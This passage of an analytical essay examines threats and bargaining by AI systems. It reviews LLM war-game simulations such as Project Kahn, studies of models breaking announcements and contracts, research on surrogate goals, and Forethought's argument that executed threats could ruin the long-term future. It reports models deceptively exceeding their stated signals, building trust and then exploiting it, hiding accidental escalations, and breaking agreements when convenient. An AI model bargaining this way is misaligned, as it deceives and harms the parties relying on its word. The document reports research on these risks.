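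Institutions also take time to learn how to handle threats. In the early 1970s, firms in Argentina paid large ransoms quickly, and demands rose until guerrillas received $60 million for one businessman in 1975. The insurers developed their current system partly in response. If AI systems made threats much more often, they could carry out far more of them during a similar period of trial and error, before anyone agreed on better rules.

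## Language models in bargaining and crisis simulations

In a simulation, researchers can record every threat a language model makes, including ones that news archives would miss. They can also rerun the same dispute with one detail changed. But most of these experiments measure what models announce and how their opponents react, and few count how often a model carries out a threat after its opponent refuses.

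### A simulated nuclear crisis

In *AI Arms and Influence* (2026), Payne, a professor of strategy at King's College London, had language models play the leaders of two rival nuclear powers in a simulation called Project Kahn. The players were OpenAI's GPT-5.2, Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4 and Google's Gemini 3 Flash. Each pair of models played six games, and each model played one game against a copy of itself, for a total of 21 games and 329 turns.

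On each turn, both models simultaneously chose from 30 options, ranging from complete surrender to a nuclear attack on the other side's capital and cities. Each option had a score between −95 and 1,000, which the models couldn't see. Each model also declared what it was about to do, and what it would do if the opponent took certain steps, but could do something else. Territory moved towards whichever side escalated further, and a lead of five points ended the game.

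| Model | Action matched the signal | Action went further | Action fell short |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | 75.3% | 9.9% | 14.8% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 71.7% | 17.8% | 10.5% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 50.0% | 24.2% | 25.8% |

Claude's milder actions matched its signals 84% of the time, but 70% of its actions in the middle of the ladder and 60% of those near the top went further than it had signaled. Payne interprets this as a strategy of building trust when the stakes were low and exploiting it later.

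The scoring may explain part of this pattern. An action counts as a match if it is within 50 points of the signal. The conventional military options are close together, so a model could announce limited sanctions (20 points), launch limited air strikes (60 points), and still match. Most neighbouring nuclear options are at least 75 points apart, so a model that went one step further than it had announced usually counted as deceptive.

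The signals also came too late to serve as warnings. Each model saw its opponent's signal only on the following turn, along with what the opponent had done, so a model that announced a strike and launched it on the same turn gave its opponent no chance to concede.

### What followed the threats

The conditional declarations are closer to Alice's threats, because they could influence later turns. Payne counted 285 threats of the form "if you do this, I will do that". The opponent de-escalated on the turn after 77 of them (27%).

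This figure isn't comparable to the 41% success rate of military ultimatums in Sechser's data, because those ultimatums demanded that the target change something, whereas many of the models' threats were meant to deter. In one game, Claude warned that any nuclear launch against its territory would bring an immediate response. An opponent that never launched would have complied, but Payne's measure would count the threat as a failure unless the opponent also de-escalated. GPT-5.2 made 241 of the 285 threats, so the overall figure mostly reflects that model's threats.

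Payne reports that GPT-5.2 made seven times as many conditional threats as Claude and consistently failed to back them up, while Claude's actions stayed closer to its warnings. He doesn't report how often the models carried out their threats, but the code and results are public, so someone could check each threat against the turns that followed.

The results allow a rough estimate of how often models carried out the most extreme threat. By Payne's percentages, a model reached the option of threatening the enemy's major cities, or a more extreme one, in 18 of 42 cases, counting each model in each game separately. In one of the 18, Gemini deliberately chose an all-out nuclear attack. In two others, GPT-5.2 chose something less extreme and a simulated accident turned it into an all-out attack. The rate is therefore about 6% by choice and 17% including accidents. But in some cases the model never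 had to decide whether to carry out the threat. In one game, GPT-5.2 won as soon as it threatened Claude's cities.

Opponents could also misjudge a model that had a record of empty threats. GPT-5.2 lost all four of its games against other models when there was no deadline, but won six of eight when there was one. In one game with a deadline, GPT-5.2 held back for 18 turns, and Gemini concluded that its warnings were a bluff. GPT-5.2 then chose a campaign of nuclear strikes, which an accident turned into an all-out attack. For most of the game, bluffing had lowered the share of threats that GPT-5.2 carried out, but it also led Gemini to dismiss a serious one.

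In the simulation, each nuclear-level action had a 5% to 15% chance of accidental escalation, and at least one accident happened in 18 of the 21 games. Only the side whose action escalated knew that it was unintended. No model told its opponent, although the prompts suggested that they consider doing so, and the opponents treated the accidents as deliberate. Similar mistakes could make a threatener that relies on reputation look more willing to follow through than it is, and could provoke retaliation for unintended harm.

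The simulations also gave little support to Schelling's argument that more certain threats are less likely to be carried out. When Claude played a copy of itself, each side found the other highly credible, and rapid nuclear escalation led to a decisive result in seven turns. GPT-5.2's game against itself lasted 40 turns, and neither side went beyond announcing that nuclear weapons were under consideration. Both pairs had high credibility, but GPT-5.2 was credible because it reliably showed restraint. Each pair played only one game, so these results do little more than give a reason to ask what a system is credibly committed to.

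### Why no model conceded

In the tournament, no model chose any of the eight options that involved giving something up, even a symbolic gesture. The most accommodating option they chose was to return all forces to their positions before the crisis, which they did 45 times, or about 7% of the time. Payne suggests that training may have made escalation easier for models to learn than surrender, or that they may have treated any concession as ruinous to their reputation.

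A simpler explanation is that the rules gave the models a reason to do many of the things they threatened, whether or not they had threatened them. Territory moved towards the side that escalated further, so a model that withdrew would lose ground unless its opponent withdrew at least as far. Unlike Alice, who loses 10 by carrying out her threat, a model in this game could win by carrying out its own. Nuclear combat weakened both sides' forces, but the game counted as mutual destruction only if both launched all-out attacks on the same turn.

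The prompts pushed in the same direction. In one scenario, the models read that the side that struck first would "likely survive and dominate". In another, they read that defeat would mean the end of their government and the imprisonment or execution of its leaders. In a third, allies were waiting to defect from whichever leader looked weak. No real leader or population stood to suffer, and a model had nothing to lose by taking the scenario literally.

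Still, the prompts didn't determine everything. In the first-strike scenario, Gemini launched an all-out attack on the fourth turn, while Claude opened by returning its forces to their starting positions because it doubted the intelligence reports. Payne acknowledges that 21 games are too few to establish all the findings with confidence, and Live Science noted in *AI war games almost always escalate to nuclear strikes, simulation shows* that the paper had not been peer-reviewed.

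Models had also escalated in earlier war games. *Escalation Risks from Language Models in Military and Diplomatic Decision-Making* (Rivera et al., 2024) tested models in simplified conflicts, and Payne summarizes its finding as a tendency to escalate in several of them. According to Futurism's *Drop 'Em If You Got 'Em*, all five models were willing to recommend using nuclear weapons, and GPT-4's reasoning included the line "We have it! Let's use it." Payne's newer models could deceive an opponent and track its record over many turns, which the simpler experiments hardly tested. They still used tactical nuclear weapons in most of their games, from 64% for GPT-5.2 to 86% for Claude. Developers have since released newer models, which may behave differently.

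### Announcements and contracts

Other experiments examine whether models do what they say in less dramatic settings. *When Agents Lie* (Shi, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tested three frontier models in six games, each repeated for ten rounds. Before every move, a model wrote a private plan and then made a public announcement. In the conditions with the most deception, more than 90% of broken announcements had already contradicted the private plan, so the models had not simply changed course after the announcement. The same model could be completely honest in one game and break nearly all its announcements in another.

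Shi and colleagues also found that some models treated announcements as binding and others treated them as non-binding. The resulting differences in payoffs appeared at the start and lasted through all ten rounds. If the same were true of threats, Alice's system might mean what it announced while Bob's took it for a bluff. Bob would then refuse a demand he would have met had he believed the threat, and Alice would carry out the threat. Testing each model separately would not reveal this problem.

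Models also break formal agreements. In *Evaluating Rational Contracting in Natural Language* (2026), model agents negotiated multi-stage contracts that depended on later events. They tended to violate the contracts when that was convenient, although keeping them would have secured the gains from trade. Telling the agents not to violate the contracts, or having them deal with each other repeatedly, reduced violations but often made the agents perform substantially worse.

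This suggests that a model left to itself would often abandon a threat once carrying it out was against its interests, like Alice when she can still back down. A model that expected to meet the same parties again might follow through more often, as the reputation models predict. But contract-breaking can also lead to threats being carried out, because a target has less reason to pay if the threatener may take the payment and do the harm anyway.

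Developers can take the choice of whether to carry out a threat away from the model. *Commitment To Cooperation With Self-Negotiated Contracts* (2026) describes a game in which agents agree, before anyone moves, on how they will help each other cross a board. In one version, the agreement becomes a structured contract that software enforces. In another, a separate judge model reads the whole conversation on every turn and decides whether a proposed move falls under the agreement. These contracts are for cooperation, but similar methods could bind an agent to a threat. If a judge model enforced the threat, the harm would depend partly on how it interpreted ambiguous wording.

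### Punishing at a cost

The ultimatum game includes a small threat, because a responder who rejects a low offer gives up money to deny the proposer a larger sum. *Do LLM Agents Negotiate Rationally?* (2026) reviews several studies which found that language models reject low offers, as people do, unless the prompt tells them to act as purely rational maximizers. With that instruction, a model can accept nearly any offer.

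Many experimenters deliberately use prompts this way. *Effects of Theory of Mind and Prosocial Beliefs on Steering Human-Aligned Behaviors* (2025) describes 2,700 ultimatum games with six models, in which prompts assigned beliefs to the players. It compares the players' behaviour with the shares expected of people who hold such beliefs. A rejection rate from games like these describes a model playing an assigned character. An AI agent bargaining for a company would also have instructions, but its developer and user would write them, and might not think about threats at all.

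Without such steering, models often behave unlike people. In *Benchmarking large language model agent societies against human behavioural distributions* (2026), only one model in twelve made offers in the ultimatum game that matched the human average of 40% of the sum. In the prisoner's dilemma, where each player gains by betraying the other but both do better if they cooperate than if they both betray, people cooperate 20% to 50% of the time. Every model either cooperated far more than that or didn't cooperate at all.

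Punishment has also failed to work among language models as it does among people. In a public-goods game, players contribute tokens to a common pot that benefits everyone, but each has an incentive to contribute nothing. In some versions, players can then pay to reduce one another's tokens. *LLM Agents as Static Level-k Players in Behavioural Games* (2026) compares models of several sizes with people. Allowing punishment raised people's final-round contributions by about twelve tokens but lowered the models' by between 0.25 and 2.32 tokens. Some of the models punished the players who contributed most.

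The models also showed little sign of retaliating. The correlation between the punishment an agent received in one round and the punishment it dealt in the next ranged from −0.13 to +0.12. If agents like these threatened one another, the threats might do harm without changing anyone's behaviour. The usual argument that credible punishment rarely has to be carried out assumes that targets change their behaviour to avoid it.

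Some models change their behavior depending on how others treat them. Payne and Alloui-Cros (2025), as summarized by Payne, collected nearly 32,000 decisions from models playing repeated prisoner's dilemmas. Google's Gemini exploited cooperative opponents and retaliated against those who betrayed it. OpenAI's models stayed highly cooperative and did badly against hostile opponents as a result. So a general claim that language models do or don't retaliate would be wrong for some of them.

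An audience can also affect punishment. In *Validating Generative Agent-Based Models of Social Norm Enforcement* (2025), simulated people punished selfish behaviour 16% less when their decisions were private. The paper attributes this difference to concern for reputation, the same motive that led the extortionist with twenty targets to make an example of one. But the researchers had chosen an agent design that reproduced human results. The base agents differed in how much they punished only when assigned personas, and they ignored a partner's record of punishment unless prompted to consider it. The 16% difference may reflect how well a model can imitate people more than how it would behave when bargaining for itself.

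### Models on the receiving end

Oesterheld and colleagues tested whether a model, as the target of threats, could take a threat to burn money as seriously as a threat to hurt its user. They wrote 101 scenarios, each with an ordinary threat and a harmless substitute that would cost the threatener just as much. The model could only give in or refuse.

If a prompt explains surrogate goals and asks the model to adopt one, the model may be less willing to give in to a surrogate threat because it knows the threat is harmless. Oesterheld and colleagues therefore split the task into three separate prompts. The first asks whether the scenario contains a surrogate threat. If it does, the second translates it into the corresponding ordinary threat. The third asks the model how it would respond to the translated version, without mentioning surrogate goals.

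This method worked about as well as fine-tuning (further training on examples). The three-step method had the fewest side effects, because it leaves other questions unchanged if the first step works. Fine-tuning and simple prompting had strong undesirable effects on some tests for some models. The fine-tuning experiments used GPT-3.5, which was several generations old when the paper appeared in April 2026.

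The experiment measures how closely a model's responses to the two kinds of threat match. They would match perfectly if the model always gave in or always refused, so the experiment can't show how often a threatener would have to follow through. No threatener in the scenarios follows through. The experiment does show that developers can shape a model's response to threats fairly precisely, at least when the threats are simple and the model has only two possible answers.

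### Hasty commitments

The Center on Long-Term Risk's 2026 agenda focuses more directly on the mistakes that could lead to clashes. DiGiovanni proposes testing whether models endorse commitments that would rule out safe Pareto improvements, including when a user asks for such a commitment. Other tests would check whether models overlook such improvements when they would clearly help, misunderstand them, or are overconfident about questions that experts still dispute. One test would give a model a high-stakes decision, plenty of time and suitable tools, and check whether it gathers relevant information before committing.

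That last test is directly relevant to commitment races. *Evals for “SPI-incompatible” behavior and reasoning* (DiGiovanni, 2026) sets out the workflow and what should count as an unambiguous failure. The plan is to begin with ordinary conversations, then move to negotiations between agents that delegate to other agents, and eventually use environments such as Project Kahn.

The agenda gives no failure rates, and its evidence about current models is anecdotal. DiGiovanni and his colleagues have found the models "mostly poor" at reasoning about safe Pareto improvements, even with substantial background material, although the models help with some conceptual tasks. He thinks clear failures may appear in only a small fraction of high-stakes bargaining prompts, and he is unsure how well results from current systems will apply to future ones. He also warns that training models to avoid these failures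 could have large harmful effects elsewhere, which is one reason the tests look for narrow reasoning errors rather than broader bargaining habits.

A model could reason without errors and still respond to threats in a way that leads to harm, because its response depends on its decision theory. Models tend to break contracts when convenient, which looks more like causal than updateless reasoning, but this may only reflect short-sightedness or a prompt that rewards immediate gains.

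DiGiovanni cites Cooper and colleagues for the claim that attitudes to decision theory are not self-correcting. If so, we can't assume that models will converge on the best policy towards threats as they become more capable. A model that favours one theory may judge the alternatives by that theory's standards and so keep favouring it. DiGiovanni raises the possibility that future systems' attitudes will depend on those of earlier systems and of the people who built them. How developers train today's models to think about decision theory might then affect how later systems respond to threats, even if the developers weren't considering threats.

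## A future divided among groups with different values

If threateners carry out one threat in a hundred, the resulting suffering depends on how many resources they put behind their threats and how they use those resources. Both the resources and the suffering could be very large in a scenario that Fin Moorhouse and William MacAskill describe in *Convergence and Compromise* (2025). The essay is part of *Better Futures*, a series from the research organization Forethought about how to improve the future if humanity survives.

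In the scenario, advanced AI has made people enormously rich, and groups with different values are dividing up the resources of space. Moorhouse and MacAskill doubt that these groups would come to agree about what is good, but are more hopeful about trade. For example, most people might want a very good version of ordinary human life, while a small group wants as much happiness as possible. The majority could take the Milky Way and the minority the other galaxies, and both would get nearly everything they wanted. Superintelligent negotiators could find such deals easily and write contracts that nobody could break.

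Trade could also reduce suffering. The Center on Long-Term Risk's *Gains from Trade through Compromise* describes a hypothetical dispute over a company that uses robots capable of suffering. Under a compromise, the company uses far fewer of them but keeps some for the most important tasks. Moorhouse and MacAskill expect that a minority who cared about digital minds could pay everyone else to treat those minds better.

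A group that would give up resources to prevent suffering is also a good target for threats. In Moorhouse and MacAskill's example, Bob cares a lot about the mistreatment of animals and Alice doesn't. She threatens to mistreat large numbers of them unless he gives her resources, which she will spend on things he considers worthless. Whether or not he gives in, he will probably think the world is worse than if she had never existed. The technology that makes contracts unbreakable might also let her bind herself to carrying out the threat.

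### How a small share could cancel the rest

On Moorhouse and MacAskill's scale, extinction is worth 0 and the best future humanity could feasibly achieve is worth 1. They call a future "mostly great" if it is worth more than 0.5.

Suppose threateners use a share *f* of all resources to carry out their threats, and everyone else puts the remaining resources to the best possible use. If a unit of resources spent on harm outweighs the good that *w* units could do, the future is worth

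(1 − *f*) − *wf* = 1 − *f* − *wf*.

| Resources spent on executed threats | *w* = 1 | *w* = 10 | *w* = 100 | *w* = 1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 0.98 | 0.89 | −0.01 | −9.01 |
| 0.1% | 0.998 | 0.989 | 0.899 | −0.001 |
| 0.01% | 0.9998 | 0.9989 | 0.9899 | 0.8999 |

A footnote in *Better Futures* uses the figures of 1% and 100 to show how threats could make the future worse than nothing. With those figures, the future would be only slightly worse than nothing by this formula, and cutting the share spent on executed threats to 0.1% would preserve about 90% of the future's value. In general, the future is worth nothing when *f* is 1/(1 + *w*).

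The weight *w* can be high for two reasons. Some people think that preventing suffering matters more than creating happiness. Others think the two matter equally, but that terrible experiences might take far fewer resources to create than equally intense good ones. The figure of 100 is illustrative and assumes that threateners use their resources to do as much harm as possible.

The formula is based on the optimistic assumption that everyone else uses their resources perfectly. In *Will morally motivated actors steer us towards a near-best future?*, a summary of the essay, MacAskill guesses that the future would be worth 5–10% of its maximum on average if humanity survives, leaving aside the risk of vast suffering. If the remaining resources did only 10% as much good as possible, spending 0.1% on executed threats with *w* = 100 would cancel all of that good.

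### When good and bad don't simply add up

The formula also assumes that twice as many happy lives are twice as good. On other views, there is a limit to how good the future can be. Forethought's *No Easy Eutopia* explains that the effect of a little suffering then depends on when the limit applies.

Suppose one star system full of flourishing people is enough to get halfway to the limit of 1. A civilization fills 10²² star systems, and one of them is full of suffering. If we subtract the bad from the good before applying the limit, the future is still worth almost 1. If we total the good and the bad separately, with the same limit on each, the good is worth almost 1 and the bad −0.5. The future is then worth no more than 0.5, so the one bad system stops it from being mostly great.

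Moorhouse and MacAskill ask what happens on each kind of view if executed threats take up a small but meaningful share of resources.

| Moral view | Prospects for a mostly great future |
|---|---|
| Limit on good, applied after subtracting the bad; bad doesn't weigh much more than good | Likely |
| The same, but bad weighs much more than good | Unlikely |
| Limit on good; good and bad totalled separately | Unlikely, and the future is worth nothing at best |
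| No limit on good; bad doesn't weigh much more than good | Uncertain |
| No limit on good; bad weighs much more than good | Unlikely |

In the fourth row, the main obstacle is limited gains from trade rather than threats, because each group wants as many resources as possible for a different purpose.

These verdicts depend heavily on views that many people would question. If we subtract the bad from the good before applying the limit, a small change can flip the future from very good to very bad. With *w* = 100, a civilization of 10²² star systems would be close to the limit if it used 0.98% of its resources to carry out threats, but far worse than extinction if it used 1%. Moorhouse and MacAskill see this kind of flip as a reason to doubt such views. They think it is more natural to total good and bad separately, but a reader objected in the comments on *How hard to achieve is eutopia?*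 that it is unclear whether to total moments, lives or galaxies.

Separate totals also make threats less distinctive, because a civilization of 10²² star systems could hardly avoid one system's worth of suffering from accidents and neglect, even if nobody made threats. Executed threats might add little to the bad total if it has a limit, but if it has none, they make the future worse however much other suffering there is.

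### An assumption rather than an estimate

Moorhouse and MacAskill assume that executed threats would take up a "small but meaningful" share of resources and work out what would follow. They don't argue for 1% or any other share, and say they "have not particularly dug into this issue, despite its importance". They add that there is little public writing on threats, partly because learning about the subject can make threats more likely, so researchers are reluctant to spread their work. Others think this caution is pointless, since a superintelligent system would think of threats by itself.

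The rest of the series doesn't fill the gap, because it concentrates on making good futures better. In the *Better Futures Discussion Thread*, Moorhouse explained that he and MacAskill left out futures worse than nothing to keep the argument focused, not because they thought such futures were very unlikely or worth ignoring.

A reader of MacAskill's summary asked whether threats would still be a problem if there were moral truths to discover, since more intelligent agents would be better calibrated about them. But Alice can agree that mistreating animals is wrong and still threaten to do it. Moorhouse and MacAskill argue that people who learned the moral truth might not be motivated to act on it. Alice also carried out 45% of her threats even when her beliefs about Bob's breaking point were perfectly calibrated.

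### From the execution rate to the share of resources

The share *f* equals the fraction of all resources that threateners stake on their threats, multiplied by the execution rate. If they stake 10% of all resources and carry out 1% of their threats, *f* is 0.1%, and with *w* = 100 the future keeps about 90% of its value. If they stake 2% but carry out 45% of their threats, *f* is 0.9% and the future keeps about 9%.

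If targets instead refused 82% of the time, and this again deterred 99% of threateners, threateners would stake only 0.02% of resources. Then *f* would fall to about 0.016%, and the future would keep 98% of its value despite the higher execution rate.

This calculation has to weight each threat by the resources behind it. Suppose one threat is backed by 1% of all resources and 99 others by 0.001% each. If the threateners carry out only the largest, they have carried out 1% of their threats but used more than 90% of the resources they staked.

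Threateners can also use the same resources again after a threat succeeds. Suppose Alice makes fifty threats in a row, staking the same 1% of all resources on each. Each threat has a 2% chance of failing, and she uses up her stake the first time one fails. The chance that she uses it up by the end is 64%. Even if each threat is unlikely to be carried out, people may therefore have little protection if threateners can keep making new ones.

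### Whether the threats would involve suffering

Alice could carry out a threat against Bob without making anyone suffer, such as by destroying things he values, stopping trade with him, or refusing to create something he wants. Moorhouse and MacAskill are less worried about such threats because they think Alice would usually get more leverage from threatening a specific harm. For example, if Bob weighs suffering 100 times as heavily as happiness, he would lose 100 times as much from Alice using resources to create suffering as from her declining to use them to create happiness.

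Destruction may take fewer resources than this comparison suggests. If one unit of resources could destroy a thousand units of what Bob values, he would fear destruction more. But Bob can defend his property, whereas Alice could use her own resources to create suffering on her own territory, where his defences don't reach. Better defences might therefore lead threateners to threaten suffering instead.

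Another reason for optimism is that conventional threats often take fewer resources and work better. A president would probably ignore a threat to make a vast number of simulated people suffer unless he complied. The threatener could threaten the president's family or career instead. Such threats can still cause suffering, as kidnappings do, but they usually involve few victims.

This argument works better for people today than for the groups in the scenario. An AI system may have no family or body to threaten. It, or the group it represents, might care most about what happens to other beings, including beings not yet created. Bob might also be too well protected for a conventional threat to work.

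Few people care much about distant strangers, which also makes threats to harm strangers less effective. Someone who cares equally about happiness and suffering may be a poor target too. If Alice demands ten units of resources and threatens to spend one on causing suffering, Bob can refuse and use the ten to create more than enough happiness to outweigh the suffering. Threats of suffering work best on people who weigh it heavily, or who are unsure how heavily to weigh it.

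If threateners target people who care about distant victims, and those people hold 1% of all resources, threateners can't extort more than 1%. They would lose overall if they spent more than that on carrying out threats, so *f* should stay below 1% as long as they judge their prospects accurately and want only to gain resources. If the targets hold only 0.1%, the future keeps at least about 90% of its value at *w* = 100.

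The actual share could be much lower than the limit. Suppose Bob holds 1% of all resources and would give up 100 units to stop Alice from spending one unit on suffering. She could demand everything he has by staking just over 0.01% of all resources. If she carried out 10% of such threats, *f* would be about 0.001%, and the future would lose only about 0.1% of its value. A threatener who didn't know how much Bob cared might stake more to be safe, and one who was overconfident or hated Bob might exceed the limit.

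The targets might also control a larger share of resources than their share of the population. People who want only a comfortable life would need very little of outer space, so most of it might go to people who always want more. Moorhouse and MacAskill's rough guess is that altruists would be about ten times as common in that group as in the general population. If one person in a thousand were an altruist, altruists might control about 1% of that group's resources.

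With more groups, it is more likely that some have good values and can trade for what they want. But in the comments on MacAskill's summary, Moorhouse pointed out that the amount of bad in the future could also grow with the number of actors. Any of them might make threats. Moorhouse and MacAskill think that people with good values could lose most of their resources to extortion even if nobody carried out a threat. Such people may be less willing than others to make threats of their own.

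### Suffering on purpose and as a side effect

Executed threats are one source of agential suffering. Others are cruelty, hatred and excessive punishment, where the agent wants the victim to suffer or thinks the victim deserves it. A threatener may not want the victim to suffer and may even dislike causing the harm, so an AI system could cause agential suffering on a large scale without being malicious.

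Much of today's suffering is a side effect. Moorhouse and MacAskill note that factory farms slaughter more than 70 billion land animals a year, and that future people might create digital servants with bad lives because they would benefit from doing so. Farmers gain nothing from the animals' pain itself, and may reduce it if that is cheap. By contrast, Alice's threat works better the more Bob dreads it, so she has a reason to choose whatever he thinks is worst.

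Executed threats could therefore matter as much as side effects that use far more resources. Suppose industries that cause suffering as a side effect used 10% of all resources, and each unit they used cancelled the good that one unit could do elsewhere. At *w* = 100, executed threats would do the same harm with 0.1% of resources. If those industries used half of all resources, executed threats would have to use 0.5% to match them.

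Trade might make side effects rarer, because people who care about suffering could pay others to cause less of it. But paying would also show potential threateners how much the payers care. If Bob bought better conditions for the company's robots, Alice would learn what to threaten him with. A surrogate goal would help only if it could redirect her threats towards something harmless while he kept trying to help real victims.

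### Laws against threats

Groups that expect to bargain for a long time could agree to outlaw threats. Most legal systems already punish threats of violence, and they may refuse to enforce a contract signed under duress. If such laws covered all the groups dividing up space and were reliably enforced, few threats would be worth making.

Existing laws would not cover everything, however. Moorhouse and MacAskill point out that Bob may legally ask Alice for money because he will otherwise be sad, even if his sadness distresses her. Current laws also give people few ways to stop someone from threatening to withhold a large benefit. Moorhouse and MacAskill suspect it might be very hard to draw an objective line that excludes every threat that destroys value.

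A group could also avoid the law by changing what it wants. MacAskill notes that some groups might modify themselves to produce things others consider bad unless paid not to. If Alice made herself enjoy mistreating animals, she could say she was offering to give up a pleasure for a fair price. A court would have to work out why she had changed, and whether she would have done so if nobody had been willing to pay.

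Banning the harm itself would be simpler. If nobody could legally create beings that suffer intensely, it wouldn't matter whether Alice wanted to create them for pleasure or for leverage. The ban would also reduce suffering that is a side effect of other activities. Most groups might lose little by accepting the ban, and those that cared most could compensate the rest.

But each group would then have a reason to hold out for more compensation. Alice might refuse to sign unless Bob gave her a large share of his resources, which would be much like the threat the ban was meant to prevent. Moorhouse and MacAskill say it is "not obvious" that a legal system that could reliably prevent such threats would be stable and acceptable to everyone. A group that expected to gain from threats would have little reason to join, and one that became much stronger might leave.

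Broad powers to ban things could also do damage. Moorhouse and MacAskill worry that a majority might outlaw activities it doesn't care about but a minority values highly, and they compare this to today's bans on psychedelic drugs. A narrow ban on extreme suffering would carry less risk, but the groups would still have to agree on which beings can suffer and find some way to inspect what others were doing in distant galaxies.

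Moorhouse and MacAskill still conclude that people should try hard to prevent threats that destroy value, even if that means giving up a lot, because most of the moral views they consider are sensitive to such threats. Under the simple formula with *w* = 100, cutting *f* from 0.5% to 0.1% would raise the value of the future from about 0.5 to 0.9. A society could give up as much as 40% of its resources to achieve that and still be better off.
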